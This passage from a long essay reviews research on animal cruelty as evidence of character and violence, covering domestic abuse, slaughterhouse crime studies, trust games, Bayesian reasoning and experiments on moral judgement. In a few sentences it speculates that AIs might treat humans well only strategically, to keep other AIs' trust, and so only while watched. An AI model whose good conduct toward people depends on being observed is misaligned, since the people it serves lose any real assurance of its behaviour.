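Frick and colleagues asked parents when their children's behaviour problems began. The median age for hurting animals was six and a half, earlier than for bullying, cruelty to people, vandalism or fire-setting. This order is consistent with the graduation hypothesis, but it could also reflect what young children are able to do. A six-year-old can easily pull a cat's tail but has fewer chances to vandalise property, so a child who goes on to do all these things might hurt animals first just because it is easiest.

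Better evidence requires following the same people for years. Few studies have done this, and much of what they report concerns how people become cruel to animals rather than how that cruelty affects them. Knight and colleagues used an American survey of 1,614 people that ran from 1990 to 2004, and found that violence between parents predicted their children's history of animal abuse 14 years later. In these families, violence between people came before cruelty to animals, although different people committed them.

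In McVie's study of about 4,300 young people, four in five of those who abused animals drank alcohol every week. This fits the general deviance hypothesis if the other young people drank much less. It doesn't show that the cruelty came before the drinking or caused it.

*Exploring the Linkages between Animal Abuse, Domestic Abuse, and Sexual Offending* (Diemer, Gallant and colleagues, 2024) reports a review by Alleyne and Parfitt of 23 studies of adults who had abused animals. The review found no clear evidence that animal cruelty comes before violence against people, as the graduation hypothesis requires. Some individuals do follow that order. Luke Woodham, who murdered his mother and two schoolmates in October 1997, had tortured and killed his own dog that April. In a study of nine American school shootings, Verlinden found alleged histories of animal abuse for 5 of the 11 perpetrators.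 Such cases show that cruelty to animals sometimes comes first, but researchers who start from murderers can't learn how many cruel children grow up without harming people.

### Pets in violent homes

The association is strongest inside families. Ascione interviewed 100 women who had entered a shelter to escape violent partners and 117 women whose partners had not been violent. All had pets. Among the women in the shelter, 54 per cent said their partner had hurt or killed a pet, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Diemer and colleagues describe what appears to be the same research, but give the group sizes as 101 and 120 and say the women in shelters were nearly 11 times as likely to report such harm.

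Other researchers find a smaller difference. *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions* cites a comparison in which 53 per cent of abused women reported cruelty to their pets, compared with 13 per cent of the other women. It also reports that 41 per cent of men arrested for domestic violence admitted to animal cruelty as adults, compared with 1.5 per cent of the general population. *Conceptualising Animal Abuse with an Antisocial Behaviour Framework* reports that between 25.6 and 79.3 per cent of abused women had an abuser who hurt or killed a pet, depending on whom researchers asked.

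DeViney, Dickert and Lockwood visited 53 New Jersey families with pets and a confirmed record of child abuse or neglect, and found abused or neglected pets in 60 per cent of them. The figure was 88 per cent where a parent had physically abused a child and 34 per cent where the mistreatment took other forms. Abuse of pets seems to be linked to physical violence in particular, which is some evidence that different kinds of misconduct are not interchangeable.

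But violence against pets at home is often part of violence against people. A man may hurt his wife's dog to frighten her, and Alleyne and Parfitt found that a victim's attachment to her pet affects whether this happens. Nearly one in four of the women in Ascione's shelter study had delayed going there because they were worried about their pets. The man in Tannenbaum and colleagues' story who beats his girlfriend's cat would fit this pattern. His cruelty would be good evidence that he was dangerous to her, but it wouldn't show that hurting animals had made him dangerous.

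### Violence in childhood as a common cause

Children who grow up with violence are more likely to hurt animals. In a survey by Flynn, 57.1 per cent of young men whose fathers had physically punished them in adolescence admitted to abusing animals, compared with 23.1 per cent of those whose fathers had not. Growing up with violence also makes people more likely to become violent. A violent upbringing alone could therefore produce an association between animal cruelty and violence against people, even if hurting animals had no effect on anyone's character.

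Cruelty to animals and violence against people can be linked because they share a cause, even if neither leads to the other. In an invented example, 100 boys out of 1,000 have violent fathers. Each of these boys has a 30 per cent chance of being cruel to animals and, independently, a 30 per cent chance of becoming a violent adult. For the other 900, both chances are 5 per cent. On average, 75 of the 1,000 boys will be cruel to animals, and about 11 of those (15 per cent) will become violent. Of the 925 who are not cruel, about 64 (7 per cent) will become violent. The cruel boys are about twice as likely to become violent, although in this example their cruelty to animals has no effect on whether they do.

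A researcher who compared only boys with violent fathers would find no association, and neither would one who compared only the other boys. This is why it matters whether studies take childhood into account. A common cause would count against Kant's claim that cruelty changes character, though cruelty could still reveal character.

Bègue and colleagues carried out the largest recent survey on the causes of animal cruelty. They questioned 55,040 students across France between November 2023 and February 2024, and 6.4 per cent said they had abused an animal. Men were about three times as likely as women to say so. Students who had grown up with violence in the family, or had seen their father attack their mother, were particularly likely to report it. So were students who were callous, had trouble controlling their impulses, sought out excitement or drank more.

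This would be expected if several common causes were at work, and the sample was large enough for the researchers to consider them together. But the students answered all the questions at one time, so the survey can't show which came first. University students also don't represent everyone, and people with the most violent histories may rarely get into university.

McDonald, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating animal cruelty exposure into person-centered models of childhood adversity*, asked 1,072 American adults what they had suffered or witnessed as children. They sorted the respondents by their pattern of answers, which produced three groups. About 30 per cent had experienced little adversity, 35 per cent had experienced violence or abuse between people, and 36 per cent had experienced such violence or abuse and had also been exposed to cruelty to animals. The last group had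 the worst depression, anxiety and stress as adults.

The analysis identified no group whose members had typically seen cruelty to animals but little violence between people, so the two seem to occur in the same homes. However, the categories were broad. Participants counted as exposed to a form of abuse even if it had happened "rarely", and emotional abuse included being yelled at, which may be why 73 per cent reported it. The survey also covered witnessing cruelty rather than committing it. It describes homes in which future abusers may grow up, but did not measure how many of these children became abusers.

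### What researchers count as cruelty

Many researchers use Ascione's 1993 definition of cruelty as socially unacceptable behaviour that intentionally causes an animal unnecessary pain, distress or death. In practice, they count different behaviour as cruelty. *Animal Abuse as an Indicator of Domestic Violence* uses cruelty, abuse and maltreatment as synonyms and includes failing to provide food and water. *Intentional Cruelty vs Neglect* criticizes many studies for mixing deliberate harm with neglect. It lists the Massachusetts comparison among these studies, apparently by mistake, since that sample covered only intentional physical cruelty.

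Even deliberate harm can have very different motives. Ascione found that children and adolescents hurt animals for reasons that included curiosity, boredom and pressure from friends. Some killed a pet so that someone else could not torture it. Others had practised on animals before attacking people, the motive that best fits the graduation hypothesis. Researchers who use a questionnaire to ask only whether a person has ever hurt an animal put all these children in one group. If rehearsal does lead to violence but is rare, they could easily miss the link.

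Parents' reports are also unreliable, because children often hurt animals in secret. Offord, Boyle and Racine surveyed Canadian parents and their 12- to 16-year-olds. Boys admitted to cruelty 3.8 times as often as their parents reported it, and girls 7.6 times as often.

Since 1987 the American manual of mental disorders has listed cruelty to animals as a symptom of conduct disorder, the diagnosis for children who repeatedly violate other people's rights or the rules of society. A finding that cruel children often have conduct disorder is therefore partly true by definition. Luk and colleagues avoided this problem by using a measure of behaviour problems that contains no question about animals. Among 141 children whom clinics were seeing for behaviour problems, the 40 who had been cruel to animals still had more problems, and more severe ones, than the other 101.

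### Slaughterhouse work and local crime

Ascione's definition of cruelty excludes accepted harm, which is harm to animals that the observers' own norms permit, such as slaughter for food. Research on the Link therefore concerns people who break their society's rules about animals, and who unsurprisingly break other rules too. A slaughterhouse worker hurts animals without breaking those rules. If he becomes more violent, the general deviance hypothesis cannot easily explain it, and Kant's idea that harming animals hardens people looks more plausible.

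Upton Sinclair suggested in his novel *The Jungle* that men who crack the heads of animals all day get into the habit and practise on their friends and families. Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009), in *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, used data from 581 rural American counties from 1994 to 2002 to test whether crime rose when more people worked in slaughterhouses. They controlled for the number of young men, poverty, unemployment, immigration and other factors, as well as anything about a county that didn't change over the period, such as its location.

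For comparison, the researchers used five other industries: iron and steel forging, truck trailer manufacturing, metal stamping for vehicles, sign manufacturing and industrial laundering. They chose these industries, none of which involves killing, for their mix of low pay, repetitive and dangerous work, and many immigrant workers.

In Fitzgerald and colleagues' main analysis, higher slaughterhouse employment was associated with more arrests and more reported crimes. A county with an average-sized slaughterhouse, employing 175 people, would score about 71.6 on their scale of arrests, compared with 69.3 for a similar county with none. None of the other five industries had a statistically significant effect, and they concluded that there was something special about slaughter.

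That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Their estimate for slaughterhouses was 0.013 extra arrests on the scale per worker, with a standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 0.004. The most precise estimate for any of the other industries, sign manufacturing, had a standard error of 0.013, so the analysis would probably have missed an effect there as large as the one for slaughterhouses. The estimate for industrial laundering was 0.086, more than six times the slaughterhouse figure, but it was too uncertain to be statistically significant, so the data don't establish that slaughterhouses are worse than laundries.

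The scale of arrests is also an odd measure of hardening, because it includes forgery, burglary and vandalism as well as rape and assault. When Fitzgerald and colleagues looked at offences separately, the results depended on which years they included. From 1994 to 1997, counties with more slaughterhouse workers had more arrests in total and more for violent crimes. The reported ratios imply that 175 workers would mean about 8 per cent more arrests in total and 4 per cent more for violence. Over the whole period to 2002, both effects disappeared, but significant effects appeared for rape and other sex offences. They tested eleven outcomes in each of two periods, so chance alone would produce about one significant result.

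The researchers suspected that a change in the official statistics had weakened the results. From 1998 the slaughterhouse category included small businesses that kill and butcher animals for the animals' owners, which added 514 businesses with one to four workers each. But the analysis counted workers rather than businesses, and the average number of slaughterhouse workers per county rose only from 63 to 65 that year. So small a change seems unlikely to have hidden a real effect on violent crime.

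A larger problem is that the figures are for whole counties, so we can't tell whether slaughterhouse workers committed the extra crimes. A new plant brings strangers, low wages and high staff turnover to a small town, and the controls may not account for all of this. If the workers did become more violent, hardening is only one possible reason. An earlier researcher, Broadway, suggested that stress at work might contribute to crime in these towns, along with depression, divorce and alcoholism. A worker who drinks because the killing distresses him still feels sympathy for animals, and that sympathy may be why he finds the job unbearable.

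Fitzgerald and colleagues compare slaughterhouse work with other jobs that involve violence or power over others. They cite research on violence by soldiers and prison guards outside their duties. They also mention the theory that executions encourage murder by making killing seem legitimate, though they describe the evidence for it as mixed. These parallels are suggestive, but soldiers and guards deal with people, and the dispute is over whether harming animals has the same effect.

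### Empathy and humane education

Research on empathy gives some support to Kant's assumption that sympathy for animals and sympathy for people are closely connected. Bègue and colleagues cite several studies in which children and adults with more empathy were less likely to mistreat animals. They also report that callousness (a lack of guilt and concern for others) predicts cruelty to animals better than low empathy does. The same is true of violence towards people. A boy who knows that a dog is in pain but doesn't care is therefore a greater worry than one who doesn't notice.

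Callousness is associated with both cruelty to animals and violence against people, so the two probably have something in common in people's characters. But these are correlations, and the callousness may have come before any cruelty to animals. Hartman and colleagues studied 290 children aged 7 to 12, about 16 per cent of whom had hurt an animal, and found that callous traits predicted which children had done so. If callousness is already present at that age, years of cruelty can hardly have produced it, although cruelty might still make it worse.

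Kant also thought that kindness to animals develops kindness to people. Humane education, which teaches children to be kind to animals, could in principle test this. In his bulletin for OJJDP, Ascione expected such lessons to be enough for young children who hurt animals out of curiosity, but he wanted clinical treatment for those whose cruelty came from psychological disturbance. He admitted that there was little empirical evidence. A good test would randomly assign some school classes to the lessons and examine how the pupils treated other people some years later. If the pupils only gave kinder answers about animals on a questionnaire, that would do little to support Kant's claim.

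## How much one act tells an observer

Suppose all a woman knows about the man next door is that he once beat a dog so badly that an animal welfare society opened a file on him. Research on the Link gives her a reason to think he is more likely than other men to be violent towards people, but it doesn't directly show how likely he is to be violent.

She can work it out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. (A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.) In this form it is:

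odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often people with a trait do something, divided by how often people without the trait do it. If violent people beat dogs ten times as often as peaceful people, the ratio is ten. If both groups beat dogs equally often, the ratio is one, and an observer who sees her neighbour beat a dog learns nothing about whether the neighbour is violent.

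### An estimate from Massachusetts

In the full results of the Massachusetts comparison, 37 per cent of the animal abusers had a record of violent crime, compared with 7 per cent of their matched neighbours. The woman needs a likelihood ratio, which compares the share of violent people who abuse animals with the share of peaceful people who do. The study's figures instead give the share of animal abusers who are violent.

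An odds ratio avoids the problem because it is the same whether we compare abusers' and neighbours' odds of violence or violent and peaceful people's odds of cruelty. The abusers' odds of having a violent record were 37 to 63 and their neighbours' were 7 to 93, so the odds ratio is 37/63 divided by 7/93, or about 7.8. As long as known cruelty is rare among both violent and peaceful people, the likelihood ratio is almost the same.

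Suppose she would have given any man like him a 1 per cent chance of being violent, or odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 7.8 makes the odds 7.8 to 99, or a chance of about 7 per cent. His cruelty is informative because it raises the chance about sevenfold, but he still probably isn't violent.

In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 1,000 are violent. If the society has files on one in every 1,000 peaceful adults, it has files on 99 of them. At 7.8 times that rate, it has files on about 8 of the violent adults. Only about 8 of the 107 people with files are therefore violent. The other 992 violent adults have no file, so a clean record is hardly any reassurance.

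The calculation starts from an invented figure of 1 per cent. If she had started from 7 per cent, the rate among the neighbours in Massachusetts, she would have ended at 37 per cent. It also assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in her town as in Massachusetts. That ratio applies to cruelty bad enough for someone to report, so it is probably too high for a man who once kicked a dog. And "violent" here means having a criminal record for violence, which doesn't mean that he is about to attack a neighbour.

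The ratio is uncertain because each group had only 153 people. A rough calculation that ignores the matching gives a range of 4 to 16, so the true figure could easily be 4 or 14 per cent instead of 7.

If she later learns that the man also has convictions for theft, she can't just multiply by a second ratio for theft. According to the general deviance hypothesis, the theft and the cruelty have common causes, so she would partly be counting the same evidence twice.

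### Victims who cannot answer back

A callous man may be as polite as a kind one to a boss who could sack him, so an observer can't tell them apart by their manners at work. A stray dog on an empty road gives neither man such a reason to behave well. How each treats it depends more on whether he minds hurting it, so the act is stronger evidence of his character, with a likelihood ratio further from one. Drink, or having been bitten as a child, can still affect what he does.

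Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, tested a similar idea with money and 215 Oxford students. Each student chose how to split £8 with a stranger, either keeping £7 and giving £1 or keeping £4.50 and giving £3.50. The strangers could do nothing about the choice. Each drew a card from a box in which the experimenters had mixed everyone's choices, took the money and left without knowing whose choice they had drawn.

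The students then played a trust game with each other, which most of them had not known about when they divided the £8. The first player could end the game, leaving the second with £2, or trust the second with more money. A trusted second player could keep £10 and leave the first £1, or keep £6 and leave £5. Of the students who had been generous to the strangers, 80 per cent were willing to repay trust, compared with 28 per cent of those who had been mean. These figures imply that trustworthy players had been generous about six times as often as untrustworthy ones.

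A likelihood ratio of six is high for such a small act. But the strangers were human, so we can't tell from the experiment whether generosity to animals would predict trustworthiness as well. More than a quarter of the mean students were also trustworthy.

### Common practices and paid work

Some harm to animals is poor evidence of a person's character because nearly everyone takes part in it. *Animal Maltreatment Implications for Behavioral Science Professionals* (2023) cites Flynn's observation that powerful institutions, including governments, sanction the killing of animals for meat and sport. If 95 per cent of kind people and 95 per cent of callous people eat meat, the likelihood ratio is one, and an observer can't use meat-eating to tell them apart, even if eating meat is wrong.

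Harm that is part of a job is weak evidence for a different reason. Few people kill hundreds of pigs a day, but those who do are mostly earning a living, and a kind man who needs the wages may take the job as readily as a callous one. An observer would learn more from what the job leaves up to the worker. For example, wages don't explain why he would beat pigs that are already walking quietly where he wants them to go.

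### Ordinary kindness

Being kind to a pet is weak evidence of good character. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90 per cent of trustworthy people and 80 per cent of untrustworthy people are kind to their pets. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. If an observer thinks there is an even chance that a man is trustworthy and then sees him being kind to his pet, the chance rises only to 53 per cent.

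With the same figures, an observer learns more from unkindness than from kindness, because unkindness to pets is rarer. The remaining 10 per cent of trustworthy people and 20 per cent of untrustworthy people are unkind to their pets, so seeing the man be unkind to his would lower the chance that he is trustworthy from 50 to 33 per cent. Similarly, the students' generosity was so informative partly because only 23 per cent of them were generous.

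### Animal protection in Nazi Germany

Nazi Germany is the best-known warning against trusting people because they are kind to animals. *Understanding Nazi Animal Protection and the Holocaust* (Arluke and Sax, 1992) describes how the Nazis passed laws on the slaughter of animals in April 1933, within three months of taking power. In November they passed a broader animal protection law, and its introduction stated that the purpose was "to awaken and strengthen compassion". Anyone who treated an animal roughly risked two years in prison, an exceptionally severe penalty for the time.

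The law also restricted experiments. According to the English text in German History in Documents and Images, the interior minister could license certain institutions to conduct them if the head scientist was properly trained and reliable and the animals had good accommodation. In 1936 the government regulated how restaurants killed lobsters.

An observer who judged the German government's heart by its treatment of animals, as Kant recommended for individuals, would have been disastrously wrong. Arluke and Sax think it too easy to dismiss the whole thing as hypocrisy, and they offer three other explanations:

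- Many leading Nazis seem to have been fond of animals while despising people. Hitler was attached to his dogs long before he came to power.
- The laws gave the state a way to attack Jews, because kosher butchering was one of the practices they targeted.
- Nazi ideology cared more about supposed racial purity than about species, so it could rank some animals above some people.

Some of the kindness may have been for show. Arluke and Sax acknowledge that part of the evidence comes from diaries and notes that may have been meant to make Nazi leaders look warm and human. They also say it is unclear how vigorously the authorities enforced the laws.

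Sincere kindness to animals can mislead an observer about how a person treats other people. Someone who knew the leaders well might have noticed if their affection for dogs was fake. But knowing them well would not have helped if the affection was real, because their sympathy did not extend to the people they were persecuting.

We can't estimate a likelihood ratio from a single government, and passing a law is a different sort of act from looking after a dog. Arluke and Sax say that in many respects the November law did not go far beyond British law. An observer can't tell a decent government from a murderous one by a law that both pass. But none of this makes cruelty to animals a less worrying sign.

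Prejudiced observers can misuse even that inference. Arluke and Sax suggest that German courts may have taken mistreatment of an animal as evidence of an antisocial mentality, "or even of Jewish blood".

### Kindness for an audience

Reputation can restrain callous people only if they know that others reward kindness and punish cruelty. But anyone who knows this has a reason to be kind, whatever their character, so an observer can infer less from their kindness. Good conduct is therefore weaker evidence of character when reputation is a stronger restraint. This is a problem for any argument that relies on reputation, including the argument that AIs would treat humans well so that other AIs would trust them.

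Gambetta and Przepiorka also tested this. They told some of the students from the start that a trust game would follow and that they could show their partners how they had divided the £8. In this group, 11 per cent were generous to the stranger and then chose to keep the £10, compared with 3 per cent of the students who had not known. The published percentages imply that about two-thirds of the generous students in this group repaid trust, compared with about 85 per cent of the other generous students. The difference is in the expected direction, but the link between generosity and trustworthiness was not significantly weaker in this group, so the difference could be due to chance.

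Faking is a problem in this game because, in purely financial terms, generosity is a better investment for a cheat than for an honest student. Being generous to the stranger cost a student £2.50. A student who meant to betray his partner would get £10 if she trusted him and £2 if she didn't, so her trust was worth £8 to him. If nobody trusted players who had been mean, he would profit on average from fake generosity whenever it gave him more than a 31 per cent chance of being trusted. An honest student gained only £4 from being trusted, so he needed a 63 per cent chance.

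Few students took advantage of this. Gambetta and Przepiorka suggest that even schemers relax when little is at stake, and expect more scheming when the stakes are high.

Reputation can still be useful when people are kind for strategic reasons, because cruelty can stay informative even if kindness no longer is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that concern for reputation makes 99 per cent of trustworthy people and 97 per cent of untrustworthy people kind to animals. An observer learns almost nothing from kindness, but unkindness is three times as common among the untrustworthy as among the trustworthy. Observers could then have good reason to shun cruel people without thinking any better of kind ones. AIs might likewise treat humans well because each expected the others to shun it if it didn't. This would keep humans safe only while the AIs were watching one another and had something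 to lose.

### What keeps kindness informative

Observers can give more weight to kindness that requires a sacrifice. The model in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* implies that a good deed earns trust because of what the person gives up to do it, regardless of how much good it does. On this view, a man who spends his savings on an operation for a stray cat that dies anyway gives better evidence of his character than a landowner who spares a thousand deer he had no use for.

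A large sacrifice is useful as a signal only if it deters untrustworthy people more than trustworthy ones. In Gambetta and Przepiorka's game, an honest player who cared only about money would have lost by giving up £5, since being trusted was worth just £4 to him, but a cheat could still have profited. So honest players must have some other reason to be generous. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, the people who contribute are the patient ones, who are also more likely to be trustworthy later. *Cooperating to show that you care* instead treats help that requires a sacrifice as a sign that the helper has a stake in the other person's welfare. In its honest equilibrium, people help if and only if they would later be trustworthy.

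Helping spontaneously, without weighing the cost, may be another sign of trustworthiness. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on this. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them before they decided. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. Participants who cooperated without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated, and were in fact more trustworthy.

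Yet people can also act spontaneously to impress others. Jordan and colleagues found that people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. This is risky even when done for show, since someone who agrees to help without checking what it will require may have to sacrifice a great deal.

A later paper, *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024), used a similar game with 1,306 pairs of players in each experiment. One player could pay to help a victim, and a second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. Not checking the cost of helping was again a sign of trustworthiness, but the evidence that observers trusted such helpers more was mixed.

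FORRT's replication database entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* lists one attempt to repeat Jordan and colleagues' 2016 work and records it as failed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues made that attempt in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, with a sample of 1,826, compared with 735 originally. They retested only one central result from each paper, so the failure doesn't refute everything Jordan and colleagues found, but it does make the work a weaker basis for trusting spontaneous kindness.

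An act tells an observer more if the person expected nobody to learn about it. Most of the Oxford students were in roughly this position, because they divided the £8 without knowing that their choice would matter to a partner. But the observer has to find out about the act afterwards, and needs more than the person's own word. When Gambetta and Przepiorka let students simply state how they had divided the money, 60 per cent of the mean ones claimed to have been generous. Of these 23 liars, 18 went on to choose the £10.

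A dog's owner would learn more from a hidden camera in a boarding kennel than from any number of chats with the staff. Once the staff found out about the camera, though, it would mostly show how they treat dogs when they know someone is watching.

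## How observers judge people who hurt animals

When neighbours learn that a man beat a dog, his reputation depends on what they conclude about him, whether or not the evidence justifies it. Few people use Bayes' rule to work out what they should believe. Psychologists have run experiments to find out what people actually conclude.

People can judge both how wrong it was to hurt an animal (an act judgement) and how bad the person who did it is (a character judgement). The two usually go together. Someone who plans a murder does something worse than someone who kills in a sudden quarrel, and most people would also think the planner is a worse person. But when one of the acts being compared is cruelty to an animal, people may judge one act to be worse and still think less of the person who did the other.

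### The cat and the girlfriend

Robert, the man who beat his girlfriend's cat, comes from one of two stories by Tannenbaum and colleagues that differ only in the victim. In the other, John reacts to the same news by beating up his girlfriend. In the first experiment, 68 undergraduates read both stories and compared the men on scales from 1 (definitely John) to 7 (definitely Robert), with 4 as the midpoint. The researchers swapped the names for some students in case the names themselves affected the ratings.

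On average, the students judged the actions of the man who beat his girlfriend to be more immoral than those of the man who beat a cat (3.04, where lower scores meant the girlfriend-beater was worse). They then answered eight questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic, which was more "screwed up" and which was more likely to help the homeless. Their average answer was 4.47, where higher scores meant the cat-beater was worse. They therefore thought the cat-beater had the worse character even though his actions were less immoral, and about 76 per cent of them individually made both judgments. Neither average is likely to be due to chance, although 4.47 is less than half a point from a tie.

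People who see two stories side by side may compare them more deliberately than they would if they heard gossip about one man. The second experiment avoided this problem by having each of 273 adults read about only one of the two men and rate either his act or his character from 0 to 100. They had already read about a student who cheated in an exam, a con artist who took old people's savings and a drunk driver who fled an accident. These stories gave them a sense of the scale, so that they wouldn't automatically rate any beating near 100.

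| Average rating (higher is worse) | Man who beat the cat | Man who beat his girlfriend |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 73.0 | 80.0 |
| Character | 61.4 | 51.0 |

The same split appeared, and it was moderate in size because people within each group disagreed a lot. If the scores follow a bell curve, then about 64 per cent of the time, a randomly chosen person who rated the cat-beater's character would have given a harsher score than a randomly chosen person who rated the other man's.

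Neither experiment included a man who learned of the affair and hurt nobody, so the results don't show how much beating the cat damaged the man's reputation. But observers judged him to be worse than a man who beat a woman, and it would be strange if they didn't also judge him to be worse than a man who hurt nobody.

### Whether rarity explains the result

The students thought that beating a cat was rarer than beating a girlfriend. Their average answer was 2.00 on a scale where 1 meant that beating a girlfriend was definitely more common. Perhaps they thought badly of the cat-beater only because he had done something unusual.

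Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether rarity was the cause in two ways. First, they checked whether students who thought cat-beating especially rare also thought especially badly of the man, and found almost no correlation (−0.05). Second, they compared act and character judgements again while adjusting statistically for each student's opinion about rarity, and the split remained.

This is evidence against the rarity explanation but doesn't rule it out. With 68 students, a correlation of −0.05 is compatible with a true correlation as strong as about −0.28. The students also mostly agreed that cat-beating was the rarer act, and a belief that nearly everyone shares can influence everyone's answers without producing any correlation. A stronger test would change the belief, for example by telling half the participants that the police in this town deal with beaten cats every week.

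If rarity played no part, something else must explain the result, and Tannenbaum and colleagues say their experiments were not meant to identify it. They mention research linking animal abuse to other crimes, which might make the students' inference reasonable, but few of the students had probably read it.

### Repeating the experiment

Giner-Sorolla and Chapman (2016), in *Beyond Purity*, repeated the first experiment with Americans recruited online. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis looks best afterwards. They excluded seven people who found the study familiar and three who rushed through it, leaving 87.

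The average act judgement was 3.43 and the average character judgement was 4.31. Both were on the same sides of the midpoint as before, and their differences from the midpoint were statistically significant but smaller than in the original study. A common measure of effect size divides a difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread. The effect sizes for the students' original answers were about 0.51 for the act and 0.43 for character. In the replication they were 0.30 and 0.25, a little under 60 per cent of the original sizes.

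Effects often shrink like this when researchers repeat small experiments. The direction of the effect now looks fairly secure, at least among Americans who answer questionnaires. Its size is less certain, and the smaller figures are probably safer to rely on.

### Disgust and anger

Giner-Sorolla and Chapman also asked what people felt about the two men, because they suspected that disgust goes with judgements of character and anger with judgements of acts. Asking in words barely separated the two emotions, since people's ratings of them had a correlation of 0.95. English speakers often say they are "disgusted" by things that only make them angry. Photographs of angry and disgusted faces worked better. Participants indicated which man made them feel more like the women in each set of pictures, and these answers had a correlation of only 0.36.

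On the scale where 7 meant the cat-beater, disgust averaged 4.36 and anger 3.63. These averages differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the midpoint. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two men provoked different mixtures of disgust and anger than that the cat-beater disgusted people more.

Giner-Sorolla and Chapman's *Corrigendum* (2017) later reduced the effect size for this difference from 0.42 to 0.34. It also lowered three others by 0.01 or 0.02, including the one for the act judgement, which had been 0.32. The corrections did not change which results were significant.

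The prediction about the two emotions was half right. People who felt more disgust at the cat-beater also thought worse of his character, while anger added little after controlling for disgust. But disgust and anger predicted equally well how wrong people thought the act was.

A further experiment, with 158 Americans and no animals, separated character from consequences more clearly. Some participants read about a person who wanted to hurt somebody but did no harm, and others about a person who did harm without wanting to. When they had to choose between the two sets of faces, 71 per cent of the first group chose disgust, compared with 45 per cent of the second. On a seven-point scale where low scores meant bad character, the person who wanted to do harm scored 1.91 and the person who did harm unintentionally scored 4.22. In *Moral Disgust Is Elicited By Bad Moral Character, Not Merely Impurity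 Violations*, Schaeffer and Wiggins (2019) combined this experiment with two replications of their own and also concluded that bad character can provoke disgust.

If observers care this much about what a person wants, that may explain why they judge the man who beats a cat so harshly. They may suppose that he wants something to suffer and doesn't much care whether it is a cat or a person.

The weaker anger has another possible explanation. Fan, Molho and colleagues (2024), in *Moral violations that target more valued victims elicit more anger*, report that people get angrier when they value the victim more, but not necessarily more disgusted. Most people presumably value a woman more than a cat, so they would be less angry at the man who beat the cat, whatever they thought of his character, but might be just as disgusted.

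The distinction could matter for reputation because anger makes people want to confront someone, which can be difficult or dangerous, while disgust makes them want to keep away, which is usually easy. A neighbour who feels mainly disgust might stop inviting the cat-beater round without ever reporting him or shouting at him. But these participants had no opportunity to avoid anybody, and Giner-Sorolla and Chapman leave it to later research to test what people would do.

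### As much outrage, less prison

In *Harming Cats and Dogs* (Burke, Peter-Hagene and colleagues, 2023), people eligible for jury service read about the abuse of a woman, a baby, a cat or a dog. They were equally outraged about the woman, the cat and the dog, and more outraged about the baby. But they were less likely to want a prison sentence when the victim was an animal.

This roughly agrees with the cat-beating experiments, where people thought the attack on the cat was less wrong. In the second experiment, the act score included a question about how much punishment the man deserved. Outrage may draw on judgements of both the act and the person's character, but it is distinct from both. A juror could be furious with someone who beats a dog and still think prison excessive, perhaps because she knows the law usually treats cruelty to animals as a lesser crime.

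The source of outrage also differed. It depended on how immoral people thought the abuse was when the victim was human, and on how much they thought the victim had suffered when it was an animal. *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* (2025) reports a similar emphasis on suffering. Its participants consistently rated torturing an animal as worse than killing one, but were much more inclined to rate killing as worse when the victim was human. Someone who kills a healthy dog painlessly might therefore provoke less outrage than someone who beats it and lets it live, even though death is the greater loss to the dog.

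The jurors' outrage is probably a better guide than the reluctance to jail animal abusers to how an abuser's acquaintances would react, since a person can lose his reputation without going to prison. That outrage may not extend to every species. *Some Animals Are More Equal Than Others*, with 569 participants, found that people condemn sadistic harm to pets more than the same harm to farm animals.

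### What the cat story leaves open

Some participants may have seen the beating of the cat as an attack on its owner, the man's girlfriend. That can't by itself explain why he was judged worse than the other man, who attacked her directly. But it does make the story a poor guide to how people would judge a man who beat a stray.

A more serious difficulty is that the stories changed the victim's innocence as well as its species, since only the girlfriend had deceived the man. Observers can see why a man might attack a woman who deceived him, even if they think it unforgivable. They have no such explanation for his attack on the cat, so they look for one in his character.

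Adding a third man, who beats up his girlfriend's little brother, would help to separate the explanations. If people thought him as sadistic as the man who beats up the cat, the victim's innocence would be the more likely explanation. That would mean there was nothing special about animals, but it wouldn't weaken the argument about reputation much, since most of the animals that people mistreat have done nothing to provoke it.

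The questions about character were also narrow. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a judgement of the person as an evaluation of his overall moral worth, but most of their questions concerned empathy, cruelty and whether he had normal feelings. They didn't ask which man was more honest or more likely to repay a loan. A mother looking for a babysitter would want to know about sadism, but broken promises would matter more to someone looking for a business partner, and to the AIs that, in the hopeful argument, need to trust one another's agreements.

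Some indirect evidence suggests that a bad opinion of one trait spreads to others. In Giner-Sorolla and Chapman's experiment with the would-be attacker, the character score included a question about the person's trustworthiness. Answers to it agreed so closely with answers about goodness and moral standards that the four questions could serve as a single scale. People seem to form a general impression of someone they know little about and answer most questions from it. If they do this with a man who beats a cat, they will also trust him less in business, whether or not he deserves it.

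### Thinking worse of someone who did nothing wrong

Another experiment uses a story about two women, with no girlfriend or affair in it. Karen works in a laboratory that develops breast cancer drugs. She exposes mice to radiation to give them tumours, then injects them with experimental treatments. Lisa works in an expensive pet shop, where she shampoos gerbils and ties bows on them for wealthy customers. *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects* (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016) includes the full story, which 79 people read in the original experiment.

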